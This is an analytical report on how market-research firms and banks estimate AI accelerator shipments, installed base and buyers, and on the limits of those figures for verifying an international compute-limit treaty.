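# Commercial estimates of AI chip shipments and installed base, and their use in treaty verification

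## What the estimates count and who sells them

In this report, "AI chip" and "AI accelerator" both mean a chip built for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A small number of market-research firms and investment banks sell estimates of how many of these chips manufacturers make, who buys them and how many are in service. Their customers are mainly investors and companies in the chip industry. Newspapers, researchers and governments also quote the figures, often because they have nothing better. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes its own free chip estimates, notes that the makers do not disclose exact sales for most chips and most periods.

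The same figures would matter to anyone enforcing an international agreement on AI. Suppose a group of states agreed to limit the computing capacity each could devote to AI, and each formally declared its chips to a treaty body that checks compliance. The treaty body could test those declarations only against some other figure. If factories had delivered 20 million accelerators and the declarations added up to 17 million, inspectors would know to look for the missing three million. The treaty body would also need to know who bought the chips, because the limit applies to each state, and a correct world total would not show whether one state held too many.

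### Shipments, installed base and H100-equivalents

A shipment is a unit that its maker delivers to a buyer or server assembler in a stated period, usually a quarter or a year. The installed base is the number of accelerators in service at a given date, which equals past deliveries minus those retired, lost or not yet switched on. Public figures often fail to distinguish the two. Epoch AI's totals, for instance, are cumulative sales. They include chips waiting in a warehouse for electricity and don't subtract retired chips, although Epoch AI puts a typical chip's working life at three to six years. Company statements can also be ambiguous. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were already running.

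Adding up chips of different models says little about capacity, since the fastest do many times the work of the slowest. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, which express any chip as a multiple of one H100, the Nvidia model that dominated AI computing in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is a weighted sum:

H100-equivalents = sum over all models of (number of chips × rated speed of the model ÷ rated speed of the H100)

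Epoch AI compares chips by their highest rating for arithmetic on numbers of at least 8 bits. By that measure, an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese firm Cambricon, has a reported rating of 512 trillion, so it counts as 0.26 of an H100. One and a half Trainium2 chips make one H100-equivalent, so Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips count as roughly 930,000 H100-equivalents.

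The result depends on which rating the analyst picks. The Siyuan 590 reportedly performs 345 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, against about 989 trillion for the H100, which makes it worth 0.35 of an H100, a third more than before. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that Nvidia's headline ratings assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the multiplications when a model's numbers contain zeros in a fixed pattern. The shortcut doubles the advertised speed, but according to the article no one uses it. Anyone who divides a rival chip's ordinary rating by Nvidia's headline rating will therefore understate the rival's worth by half.

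Rated speed also leaves out memory, which affects what a chip can do in practice. Epoch AI counts the H200, an improved H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, in the same category as the H100.

### Dies, packages, cards, servers and racks

A count of chips needs a unit, and the industry has at least five. Manufacturers cut a silicon wafer into dies, the bare pieces of circuitry. They join one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory that sits beside the processor, to make a package. Buyers who speak of "a GPU" normally mean a package. A package mounted on a board that supplies it with power is a card or module, and a typical AI server holds eight of these. A rack is a cabinet of connected equipment. Nvidia's Blackwell generation most commonly reaches customers as a rack called the NVL72, which contains 72 packages. An analyst could correctly count one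 NVL72 as 1 rack, 36 "superchips" (each with two packages and a general-purpose processor), 72 GPUs or 144 dies.

Nvidia itself has changed units. In March 2025, it announced that it would count GPUs by the die starting with its next generation, Rubin, as Patel and colleagues reported. It named the Rubin rack NVL144, although the rack would hold 72 packages, like the one before it. Nvidia later went back to the name NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The figure that journalists have quoted most often about Blackwell sales dates from between those two decisions.

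On 28 October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Washington that the company had shipped six million Blackwells. *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), a transcript on Investing.com, records him adding that each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package" and that the numbers exclude China. Epoch AI found that small print on his slide also counted each package as two GPUs. The six million were therefore dies, equivalent to three million packages.

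The other reading, six million packages, is very hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia received between $33,000 and $42,000 for each package in its first main Blackwell product. Six million packages at the lower price would have brought in $198 billion. Nvidia's entire revenue from AI computing hardware and related services was $111 billion between February and October 2025, and its Blackwell sales in the quarter before that were about $11 billion. Three million packages at the same price would have brought in $99 billion, which is consistent with those figures.

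The choice of unit also changes the apparent growth. Huang compared sales of 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026 with four million GPUs from the previous generation, Hopper. The 20 million figure counts dies and equals ten million packages, while Hopper chips have one die each. Sales therefore grew fivefold in dies but two and a half times in packages.

The error would be serious for a treaty body. If an inspector had only the headline figure, a state that truthfully declared three million packages would appear to be hiding three million more. The inspector can't correct for this by halving every figure from Nvidia, because the number of dies per package varies by model. The plans that Patel and colleagues described in 2025 included Rubin Ultra, with four dies in each package, and a cheaper version of Blackwell with one. The inspector would have to convert the figures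 for each model separately, which requires a breakdown that headlines seldom include.

### All accelerators or only the most powerful

Analysts who count in the same unit may still include different products. The semiconductor research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, as Data Center Dynamics (2024) reported. That one-year figure is close to Huang's four million for Hopper outside China over its whole life, from late 2022 to October 2025.

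Prices explain much of this. eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023* gives Nvidia's revenue from the TechInsights units as $36.2 billion, or about $9,600 each. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 sold for between $27,000 and $35,000 that year and that its predecessor, the A100, cost at least $10,000. An average below the price of an A100 implies that TechInsights counted many cheaper cards. Another research firm, Omdia, estimated nearly half a million A100s and H100s for the third quarter of Nvidia's 2024 financial year, which ended in October 2023. The TechInsights total averages 940,000 a quarter. Both could be right, since the TechInsights figure covers all data-centre GPUs.

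The appropriate scope depends on what a treaty limits. A limit on training the largest models would mainly concern flagship chips, while a limit on total computing capacity might have to include cheaper ones. But published totals rarely come with a list of products. Epoch AI states that it counts only flagship chips and rounds sales of the L40, a lesser data-centre GPU, down to zero. SemiAnalysis includes the L40S and the RTX Pro 6000 among the products it tracks. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 & RTX PRO Drive China's AI Chip Market* (2025) discusses the RTX PRO 6000, which has no high-bandwidth memory, alongside the H20, a reduced version of Hopper that Nvidia designed for China. A count of "accelerator cards" in China may therefore include both products, while a count of "high-end accelerators" may include only the H20.

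### The firms and their products

SemiAnalysis, the research firm led by Dylan Patel, sells the most detailed of the publicly described products, the *Accelerator & HBM Model*. This Excel workbook covers 22 chip vendors, more than 85 products and over 60 buyers, with history from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. An earlier version, the *Accelerator Industry Model*, covered 2023 to 2027. The firm builds its estimates from factory orders and compares them with a separate estimate of actual shipments. A subscription to the SemiAnalysis newsletter does not include the workbook.

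TrendForce, a research company in Taipei, follows memory makers and the factories that assemble servers. Its many publications include the *Server Market Bulletin* (2025), which appears every two weeks. The issue of 26 December 2025 was five pages long and had a list price of 9,000, with no currency shown. Omdia is best known in this field for estimating how many chips particular companies bought. The American firm IDC (International Data Corporation) runs a long-established quarterly survey of the server market, which it measures mainly in dollars.

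DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese publisher of technology news, has a research arm. Its *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts 25.951 million units for 2027, including 9.096 million from Nvidia and 8.009 million from Google. The total is up 64.5% on the year before, which implies about 15.8 million in 2026. The forecast counts units, so a Google chip counts the same as an Nvidia chip regardless of speed. The free abstract contains no threshold for "high-end".

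Investment banks produce chip estimates as a by-product of valuing shares. Morgan Stanley has forecast Amazon's chip output using the packaging schedule of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading accelerators. HSBC has estimated the price of Nvidia's racks.

| Firm | What it counts | Unit | How often | What it sells | What is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Accelerators by model and buyer, prices, memory, installed base | Chips, servers, racks, computing speed | Quarterly | Excel workbook and dashboard | Product description, some articles |
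| TrendForce | Servers and their main components | Motherboards and growth rates in the bulletin | Every two weeks for the bulletin; other reports vary | PDF reports and Excel datasheets | Highlights and tables of contents |
| Omdia | Accelerators by model and buyer | Chips | Quarterly and yearly figures appear in the press | Subscription research | Figures that journalists quote |
| IDC | Servers worldwide; accelerators in China | Dollars; cards | Quarterly for servers | Server tracker and market reports | Press releases |
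| DIGITIMES | "High-end cloud AI accelerators" by vendor and technology | Thousands of chips | Yearly totals and forecasts | Full report with charts | Abstract with selected totals |
| Investment banks | Chips, packaging capacity, prices | Chips, wafers, dollars | No common schedule | Research notes for clients | Figures that journalists quote |

Only SemiAnalysis openly advertises estimates of each major buyer's installed base, the quantity closest to what a treaty body would want. Most of the others offer shipment or revenue estimates, so an outsider would still have to work out how many chips remain in service.

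### How the figures reach the public

Some free figures come from the firms themselves, which publish them to advertise the full product. These figures can omit the quantity a reader needs. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 91% During the Fourth Quarter of 2024* (2025), for example, reports that revenue from servers with a built-in GPU grew 192.6% over the year, which is its closest figure to a chip count. That growth could come from more chips or more expensive ones, and readers can't tell from the release how much each contributed.

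Newspapers are a second route. A journalist sees a report or gets a figure from an analyst, and prints the most striking numbers. In April 2026 Reuters reviewed an IDC report on China, and Khaleej Times carried the story as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The article put total shipments in 2025 at about four million "AI accelerator cards", without defining a card or giving a margin of error. It also described the Chinese makers' 41% as a share of the "AI accelerator server market", but that figure is their 1.65 million cards divided by the four million. Their share of servers, or of money spent, could be quite different. The same phrase appears in DIGITIMES's *Chinese companies capture nearly 41% of domestic AI accelerator server market*, which is behind a paywall.

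Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* reports Omdia's estimate that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s combined in the third quarter of 2023, but its headline mentions only H100s. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* gives the figure as 500,000 H100s and multiplies it by the price of an H100 to estimate Nvidia's revenue. An unknown number of those chips were A100s, which are older and worth perhaps a third as much, so this method probably overstates the revenue.

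The Blackwell figure was similarly misreported. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gives it as six million GPUs without mentioning dies, and gives the Hopper total as "four billion" GPUs when Nvidia had claimed four million. The summary above the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* presents the six million already shipped as a forecast. Readers can catch these mistakes because Huang's own words are public, but checking a figure from a paid report against the original requires access to the report.

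Researchers are the third route and are usually more careful, but they too rely on what the firms make public. Epoch AI cites an Omdia estimate that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024, and says it does not know how Omdia divided them among models. If few of them were Trainium2, Amazon had about a million older chips, but a SemiAnalysis chart suggests only about 200,000. Omdia's own breakdown might settle what its figure meant, but without it Epoch AI has to keep that fivefold range in its later calculations.

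Commercial estimates are also seldom passed on with error ranges. Epoch AI treats the figures for Cambricon's sales from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, IDC and SemiAnalysis as single points, because the analysts do not publish the models behind them. Its estimate for Huawei does have a range, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, but Epoch AI set that range itself, partly by comparing outside estimates with one another. The spread among published figures is some guide to their accuracy, but analysts who rely on the same suppliers or read each other's work could agree closely and all be wrong.

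Subscribers to the SemiAnalysis workbook receive a new version every quarter, but a figure in an old news story stays the same. As late as February 2026, one of the few public figures for Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, was a year-old Morgan Stanley forecast of about 180,000 units in 2025. Epoch AI judged it too uncertain and left Trainium3 out of its count. It first estimated 2.5 million for Trainium2, then cut that to 1.4 million after Amazon's announcement. Epoch AI published both numbers and its reason for the change, so anyone who had relied on the first could see how far off it was. A treaty body working from press reports of a paid model would have no such record, and might keep using a figure that the firm had already told its subscribers to discard.

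## Estimates built from manufacturing capacity

Nearly every leading AI chip depends on a handful of factories. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips and does most of the packaging, while three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. An analyst who knows what those factories can produce, and how much of that capacity each chip designer has booked, can estimate chip production without information from the buyers. Such estimates are attractive for treaty verification because a state that wanted to hide chips would write its own declaration but would usually not control the foreign factories that made them.

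### From wafer to finished chip

The count begins with wafer starts, the number of blank silicon discs a factory begins to process in a given period. The area of a die determines how many fit on each wafer. The yield is the share of dies that pass testing. Epoch AI puts yields at 50% to 85% for the most advanced processes, with lower yields for large dies than for small ones.

Working dies go on to packaging. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them. TSMC makes the interposers on their own wafers, separate from the logic wafers that hold the dies, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month. A logic wafer has room for about 60 of the large dies in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while a packaging wafer yields about 14 finished Blackwell packages. When a package fails,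 the manufacturer loses the dies and memory inside it.

Epoch AI publishes formulas for the wafers and memory that a known number of chips uses up. Turned round, they give the number of chips that a known supply allows:

Chips allowed by logic = logic wafers × designer's share × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Chips allowed by memory = gigabytes of HBM × designer's share × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

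Chips allowed by packaging = packaging wafers × designer's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Unless a company has parts in stock, its output can't exceed the smallest of the three results. Which one is smallest changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's HBM (by value) and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. An estimate based on logic wafers alone would have put the ceiling roughly ten times too high that year. By March 2026, however, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) judged in the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process had become the main limit and that the packaging shortage was easing. An analyst who kept estimating output from packaging capacity after that could count more chips than the wafer supply allowed.

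### A worked example: Nvidia's B300 in 2026

Investment banks usually start from packaging. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley report from May of that year, put world demand for CoWoS and similar packaging at 1.479 million wafers in 2026. They allotted 875,000 of these (59%) to Nvidia, including 390,000 for the B300, an improved Blackwell chip. At 14 chips per wafer, the calculation is:

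390,000 wafers × 14 chips per wafer = 5.46 million B300s

A chip here is a package with two dies. The table has no column for packaging yield, so the 14 could be the number that fit on a wafer or the number that survive packaging. If 14 fit and 90% survive, the total falls to 4.9 million.

The same report gives the memory and logic that these chips would need. Each B300 has eight 36-gigabyte HBM stacks, or 288 gigabytes, so 5.46 million of them need 1.57 billion gigabytes. That is 39% of the HBM that Morgan Stanley expected AI chips to use in 2026. The report also assigns 433,000 logic wafers to the B300, or about 25 working dies per wafer. If about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, the implied yield is 42%, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. At a yield of 70%, the same wafers would supply dies for 9.1 million B300s.

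Morgan Stanley appears to have calculated both the memory and logic figures from the packaging figure, so they do not confirm the 5.46 million. If the packaging figure were wrong, they would be wrong in the same proportion. Checking the estimate would require a count of wafers or memory from a separate source.

### How the errors combine

Suppose that four inputs (total packaging capacity, the chip's share of it, packages per wafer and yield) are each uncertain by 10%. If the errors are independent, some will tend to cancel others, and the uncertainty of the product is the square root of the sum of the squares:

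√(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.20, or 20%

For the B300, that gives a range of about 4.4 million to 6.6 million. If the 10% is a standard deviation, the true number would fall outside this range about a third of the time. The estimate can be further off when the errors are in the same direction. It would be 46% too high if all four inputs were 10% too high, and 34% too low if all four were 10% too low.

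For some inputs, 10% is realistic. The published figures that Epoch AI uses for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, or 7% either side of the midpoint. Packaging yield is less certain. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each B200, with a range of $420 to $1,700. Given the cost of the parts, that range is consistent with yields of roughly 70% to 90%. Packages per wafer is the easiest input to check because it depends mostly on package size, which an inspector could measure on a finished chip.

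### SemiAnalysis's model

SemiAnalysis applies the method in more detail than the other firms describe publicly. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* has five linked modules. The main one holds shipments, prices and specifications for each product. A second tracks orders for manufacturing capacity, including logic wafers by chip and process, packaging wafers, yields, and the racks that assemblers build for customers such as Meta and Microsoft. A third traces the HBM in each chip back to the wafers that the three memory makers start, and a fourth covers optical networking parts. The fifth estimates shipments and installed base for each buyer, including cloud companies, start-ups and government AI programmes. SemiAnalysis converts each buyer's chips into rated computing speed and into the lower speed it expects them to reach when training models.

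For each product, SemiAnalysis builds a "supply view", which estimates how many chips could be made given wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory production. Its analysts then reconcile this with the "demand view", a separate estimate of shipments, and treat a gap between the two as an early sign of a shortage. This method is sound as long as the two views rest on different evidence. If analysts adjust one view to fit the other, agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is accurate.

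The product page doesn't explain how the reconciliation works or which view prevails when they differ. It gives no error ranges, no sources for the capacity orders, and no record of how past forecasts turned out. It also gives no rule for when old chips leave the installed base, which matters a great deal for a total that goes back to 2021. A treaty body would have to ask for all of this before it could judge the customer figures.

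SemiAnalysis has published some of its arithmetic. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips, it could make about 700,000 extra Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. That is between six and seven Rubin chips per wafer, while Morgan Stanley's figures imply between 12 and 13. For the Google chip, the two firms' figures are much closer, at about 14 and 15 per wafer. SemiAnalysis's Rubin figure may be lower because it includes the wafers needed for the general-purpose processors and network switches in a Rubin rack, which Chiam and colleagues point out also use 3-nanometre wafers. A reader who combined one firm's wafer count with the other's chips per wafer could be wrong about Rubin output by a factor of two.

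### Epoch AI's open dataset

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* dataset covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI works in the opposite direction from Morgan Stanley's table, starting with its own estimates of chip sales and adding chips that were finished or under way but unsold. It then calculates how much logic, packaging and memory all these chips must have used and compares those amounts with the world's supply.

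Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers, packaging and memory in different ways. For wafers, it divides TSMC's published revenue from 3-nanometre wafers by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer. That revenue was $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which gives about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter, and across 2025 Epoch AI's quarterly figures were between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. TSMC publishes nothing comparable for packaging, so Epoch AI takes year-end capacity figures from the trade press and draws a straight line between them. For memory, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated share of the market. It trusts its annual memory totals more than its quarterly ones because the market shares come from another research firm, Counterpoint, and could be wrong.

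The dataset can show whether the sales estimates are physically possible, but it isn't an independent count of chips because it starts from sales. In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers' chips would have needed 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity, so much higher sales would have required more capacity than TSMC had. The sales estimates have fairly wide margins. Epoch AI's central estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the third quarter of 2024 is about 791,000 chips, with a 90% range from 676,000 to 930,000. To carry such margins through to the results, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

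The dataset can also reveal unreported demand. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the world's HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go into the four designers' chips. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Samsung sent around seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies that December, shortly before American export restrictions took effect. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which would account for much of the remainder. A treaty body would want to do something similar, but this analysis relied on the Samsung estimate. Without it, the remainder could have been unsold memory, memory in other designers' chips, or error.

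### The banks' packaging allocations

The banks' distinctive contribution is to estimate how much of TSMC's packaging capacity each chip designer has booked, which TSMC does not publish. Chan and colleagues attribute their estimates to "Asian supply chain checks", meaning private enquiries among suppliers and other companies in the region, which analysts usually call channel checks.

The estimates agree fairly well for large customers in past years. Morgan Stanley put Nvidia's use of packaging in 2024 at 200,000 wafers, against 192,000 from JPMorgan and 187,000 from Epoch AI. For 2025, Morgan Stanley's 425,000 is 13% above Epoch AI's 377,000. The estimates differ more for Google's chips. JPMorgan estimated 70,000 wafers in 2024 for Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips, while Epoch AI estimated 51,000 for Google. Broadcom has other customers, which may account for some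 of the difference, but Epoch AI couldn't identify the cause because JPMorgan's method isn't public.

Forecasts are much less reliable. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected world packaging demand of one million wafers in 2026, with 595,000 for Nvidia, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). Ten months later both figures were almost 50% higher, although Nvidia's share had barely moved. Forecasts for small designers can also change sharply when the total does not. The May 2026 revision raised the world total by only 1%, but it cut the allocation for Marvell, which designs chips for other companies, by more than half and raised that of its Taiwanese competitor MediaTek by a third. A treaty body should therefore put more weight on totals for past years than on forecasts, and be especially wary of figures for small designers.

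Even a correct wafer allocation can produce a wrong GPU count if every wafer is assumed to yield the same number of GPUs. Of Nvidia's 875,000 wafers, Morgan Stanley assigns 90,000 to Vera, a general-purpose processor, and 60,000 to networking and other chips. The remaining 725,000 yield 9.6 million GPUs, with the number per wafer depending on chip size. A wafer holds 27 H200s but only eight of the much larger Rubin. Multiplying all 875,000 wafers by 14, the number of B300s per wafer, would give 12.3 million.

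DIGITIMES's forecast suggests that 9.6 million may itself be high. The research firm had expected Nvidia's shipments to grow 18.2% to 9.1 million in 2027, which implies about 7.7 million in 2026. The growth rate appears in *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Morgan Stanley's count includes two million H200s, which is roughly the size of the gap, but the two firms may also differ about timing or which chips count as high-end.

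### A ceiling on total output

The method works best for setting an upper limit on how many chips the world could have made. That limit has to include every factory that packages the chips, not only TSMC's. Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to have capacity for 120,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2026, and its competitors, mainly ASE and Amkor, to have another 50,000. Intel has its own packaging process, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt. Estimates for TSMC alone also differ. The range that Epoch AI uses for the end of 2026 begins at 90,000 wafers a month, while IDC (2026) reported a target of 125,000.

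Factories can also produce less than their capacity. The Japanese bank Nomura expected TSMC to reach capacity for two million CoWoS wafers in 2027 but to produce perhaps 1.8 million, because of shortages in a later packaging step and in small components, according to 卜's article *野村反驳"半导体见顶论"* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

A state breaking an agreement would declare too few chips, but a capacity ceiling can only prove that a declared figure is too high. An inspector can still use the ceiling to find the largest number of chips that could be missing. That number is small when packaging lines are full, as in early 2025. Over the whole of 2025, Epoch AI could not assign about 13% of TSMC's packaging capacity to the four designers. That is more than 80,000 wafers, enough for over a million chips the size of a B300. Some of that capacity probably went to other companies' AI chips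 and some stood idle, but an inspector would need the factory's records to tell how much.

### Stockpiles, delays and recipients

A limit for a single year can be too low if a company has parts left over from earlier years. The seven million memory stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China would be enough for 1.75 million chips that use four stacks each, as Huawei's Ascend 910B does. Companies can also store dies before packaging them. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of unfinished products in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of those units were still bare dies. A count based on packaging would leave out those dies, so a treaty body would have to ask about dies and memory as well as finished chips.

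Capacity estimates are better than sales-based estimates at counting finished chips in storage. Epoch AI calculates that export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it could not sell, and Reuters reported that the company had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year. These chips had used up wafers, memory and packaging but had brought in no revenue. They would count towards a limit on chips in existence, even if nobody had switched them on.

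Delivery also takes time. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale and that the factory finishes its logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale. In another version of the analysis, it assumed 16 weeks for logic. Morgan Stanley expected packaging demand to grow 114% in 2026. At that rate, an analyst who ignored the eight weeks between packaging and sale, and counted every chip packaged in the year as delivered that year, would overstate deliveries by about 12%.

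Some delays are much longer, because a packaged chip still has to be built into a server or rack. In November 2026 Nomura cut its estimate for Rubin chips that year by 19%, to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives Nomura's earlier figure as 2.02 million, which was close to the 2.08 million that Morgan Stanley derived from packaging in May. Nomura attributed the cut to the changeover to a new generation of products and to shortages of memory and other parts, and it expected some of the delayed racks to arrive in early 2027. An estimate based only on packaging bookings would have missed the change.

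The method is weakest at showing who receives the chips. Packaging bookings identify the company that placed the order, which for custom accelerators is often an intermediary. Google's chips appear under Broadcom and MediaTek, and some of Amazon's under Alchip, a Taiwanese design firm. Nvidia's bookings contain no information about its customers. The 5.46 million B300s in Morgan Stanley's estimate could be in any mix of countries, and a better estimate of wafers or yield would not show which. Evidence of where the chips went has to come from the companies that assemble the servers and the companies that pay for them.

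## Estimates built from server shipments and buyers' spending

Analysts also estimate AI chip numbers from what server makers sell and what the largest buyers spend. AI chips must be installed in servers to be used, and the company that pays for a server usually decides where its chips go. Counting servers is therefore a better way to identify the chips' owners than counting wafers.

### How a server tracker works

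A server tracker is a set of sales figures, usually quarterly, that an analyst divides by seller, type of machine and region. The analyst starts with a taxonomy that defines what counts as a server, when a sale counts and which company is credited with it. The rule about credit prevents double counting, since a contract assembler may build a machine that Dell sells under its own name. IDC credits sales to the brand or, when an assembler sells directly to the customer, to a group called "ODM Direct" (ODM stands for original design manufacturer).

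The analyst then gathers figures from sellers that report them and uses channel checks to test them. For sellers that don't report, the analyst estimates shipments, for example by dividing revenue by an assumed price. Suppose an assembler earns $18 billion from AI servers in a quarter. If the analyst assumes a price of $180,000 per server, the estimate is 100,000 servers, but at $150,000 it rises to 120,000.

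Much of the market may need such treatment. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), IDC's release for the second quarter of 2026, puts ODM Direct at $89.7 billion, or 53.9% of the total, without naming the assemblers. The five sellers it names together account for 30.5%. IDC gives no margin of error for these figures, but its rankings hint at one. In Seminara and Fernandez (2025), IDC declared a tie between two companies with 3.7% and 3.6% of the market but ranked a third separately at 3.0%.

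To get from servers to chips, the analyst needs one more number:

AI chips delivered = AI servers shipped × chips per server

In IDC's 2026 release, GPU server revenue of $87.4 billion at an average price of nearly $170,200 implies about 514,000 servers in the quarter. That was 10.8% fewer than a year earlier, although revenue grew by 28.1%. Stolarski and colleagues attribute the higher prices mainly to shortages of memory and other components, but they do not separate this effect from a shift to more powerful machines. They also do not give the average number of GPUs per server, so the release can't show whether chip deliveries rose or fell. Revenue from servers with other accelerators more than tripled to $27.5 billion, but the release gives no average price from which to derive a count.

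### What the firms disclose about their methods

IDC publishes the clearest definitions. It counts a server as accelerated only if the seller shipped it with an accelerator installed. If the buyer adds accelerators later, the server remains "non-accelerated" in the tracker. A state could therefore keep its servers out of the accelerated category by buying ordinary ones and installing the accelerators itself. IDC's "other accelerated" category also mixes custom AI chips with FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that have many uses outside AI.

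Server revenue covers much more than processors. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Grew 19.8% Year Over Year*, a release about the second quarter of 2020, included cabinets, cables, memory, disks and bundled software in its revenue figures. The contents page of IDC's 2026 taxonomy lists headings for rack-scale servers, custom servers and the recognition of units, but the rules themselves are in the paid document. IDC also sells a tracker of contract assemblers, and says it studies the component supply chain to produce it.

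Omdia discloses less. Sukumaran's public description, in *Data Center Server Tracker*, lists the markets covered but does not explain how Omdia collects the data. Sukumaran mentions that Omdia's long-range server forecast of November 2023 came with a full list of definitions and analyst notes, but these are for subscribers. An Omdia staff biography describes the company's model of data-centre spending and capacity as a "single source of truth", but the disclaimer in Galabov (2026), *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot*, a free Omdia slide deck, warns that Omdia's materials "are not representations of fact".

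The closest TrendForce comes to explaining its method is a sentence in its *1Q25 AI Server Datasheet* (2025), which credits the estimates to the firm's expertise in chip factories and servers, combined with supply-chain information. Dell'Oro Group, another research firm, is more specific about one step. It forecasts demand for accelerators and other components from server shipments to the largest cloud companies and to everyone else, according to its *AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Data Center IT Component Market Growth* (2026).

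None of these public descriptions identifies which companies supplied data and which companies' figures the analysts had to estimate. A treaty body would need that list more than any other part of the method, because sellers' reported figures and analysts' estimates look the same in the final table.

### When one rack counts as 18 servers

The number of chips per server has become harder to determine since Nvidia began selling whole racks. Galabov expected 71,000 racks with a power capacity above 100 kilowatts to ship in 2026, most of them Nvidia's NVL72. His server chart shows 1.276 million servers in such racks, or 18 per rack, the same ratio as in 2025 and 2027. Since an NVL72 holds 72 GPUs, each "server" in Omdia's count is a tray with four GPUs, compared with eight in the older design.

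As a result, the server count can grow when the number of chips does not. If a buyer replaces an order for 1,000 eight-GPU servers with the same number of GPUs in NVL72 racks, Omdia's count rises to 2,000 servers. An inspector who still multiplied by eight would estimate 16,000 chips instead of 8,000.

DIGITIMES must also be counting trays rather than complete racks. UDN's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (2026), a summary of DIGITIMES's October 2026 server report, puts high-end AI server shipments at 2.37 million for the year, with 42% of them, or about 995,000 units, in NVL72 form. If those units were complete racks, they would contain 72 million GPUs, more than four times the 15.8 million high-end accelerators of all kinds that DIGITIMES's chip forecast implies for 2026. As trays, they contain about four million GPUs, in some 55,000 racks.

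### Omdia's table of Hopper buyers

The best-known estimate of who owns AI chips came from Omdia in December 2024. The Financial Times published it, and NZ Herald reprinted the article. Omdia estimated how many Nvidia Hopper chips the largest buyers had acquired that year, and gave some figures for AMD's competing MI300 and for chips the buyers designed themselves. The trade site DCD added a figure for Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla.

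| Buyer | Nvidia Hopper | AMD MI300 | Own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 96,000 | about 200,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 | not given | not given |
| Tencent | about 230,000 | not given | not given |
| Meta | 224,000 | 173,000 | about 1.5 million |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 | not given | not given |
| Amazon | 196,000 | not given | about 1.3 million |
| Google | 169,000 | not given | about 1.5 million |

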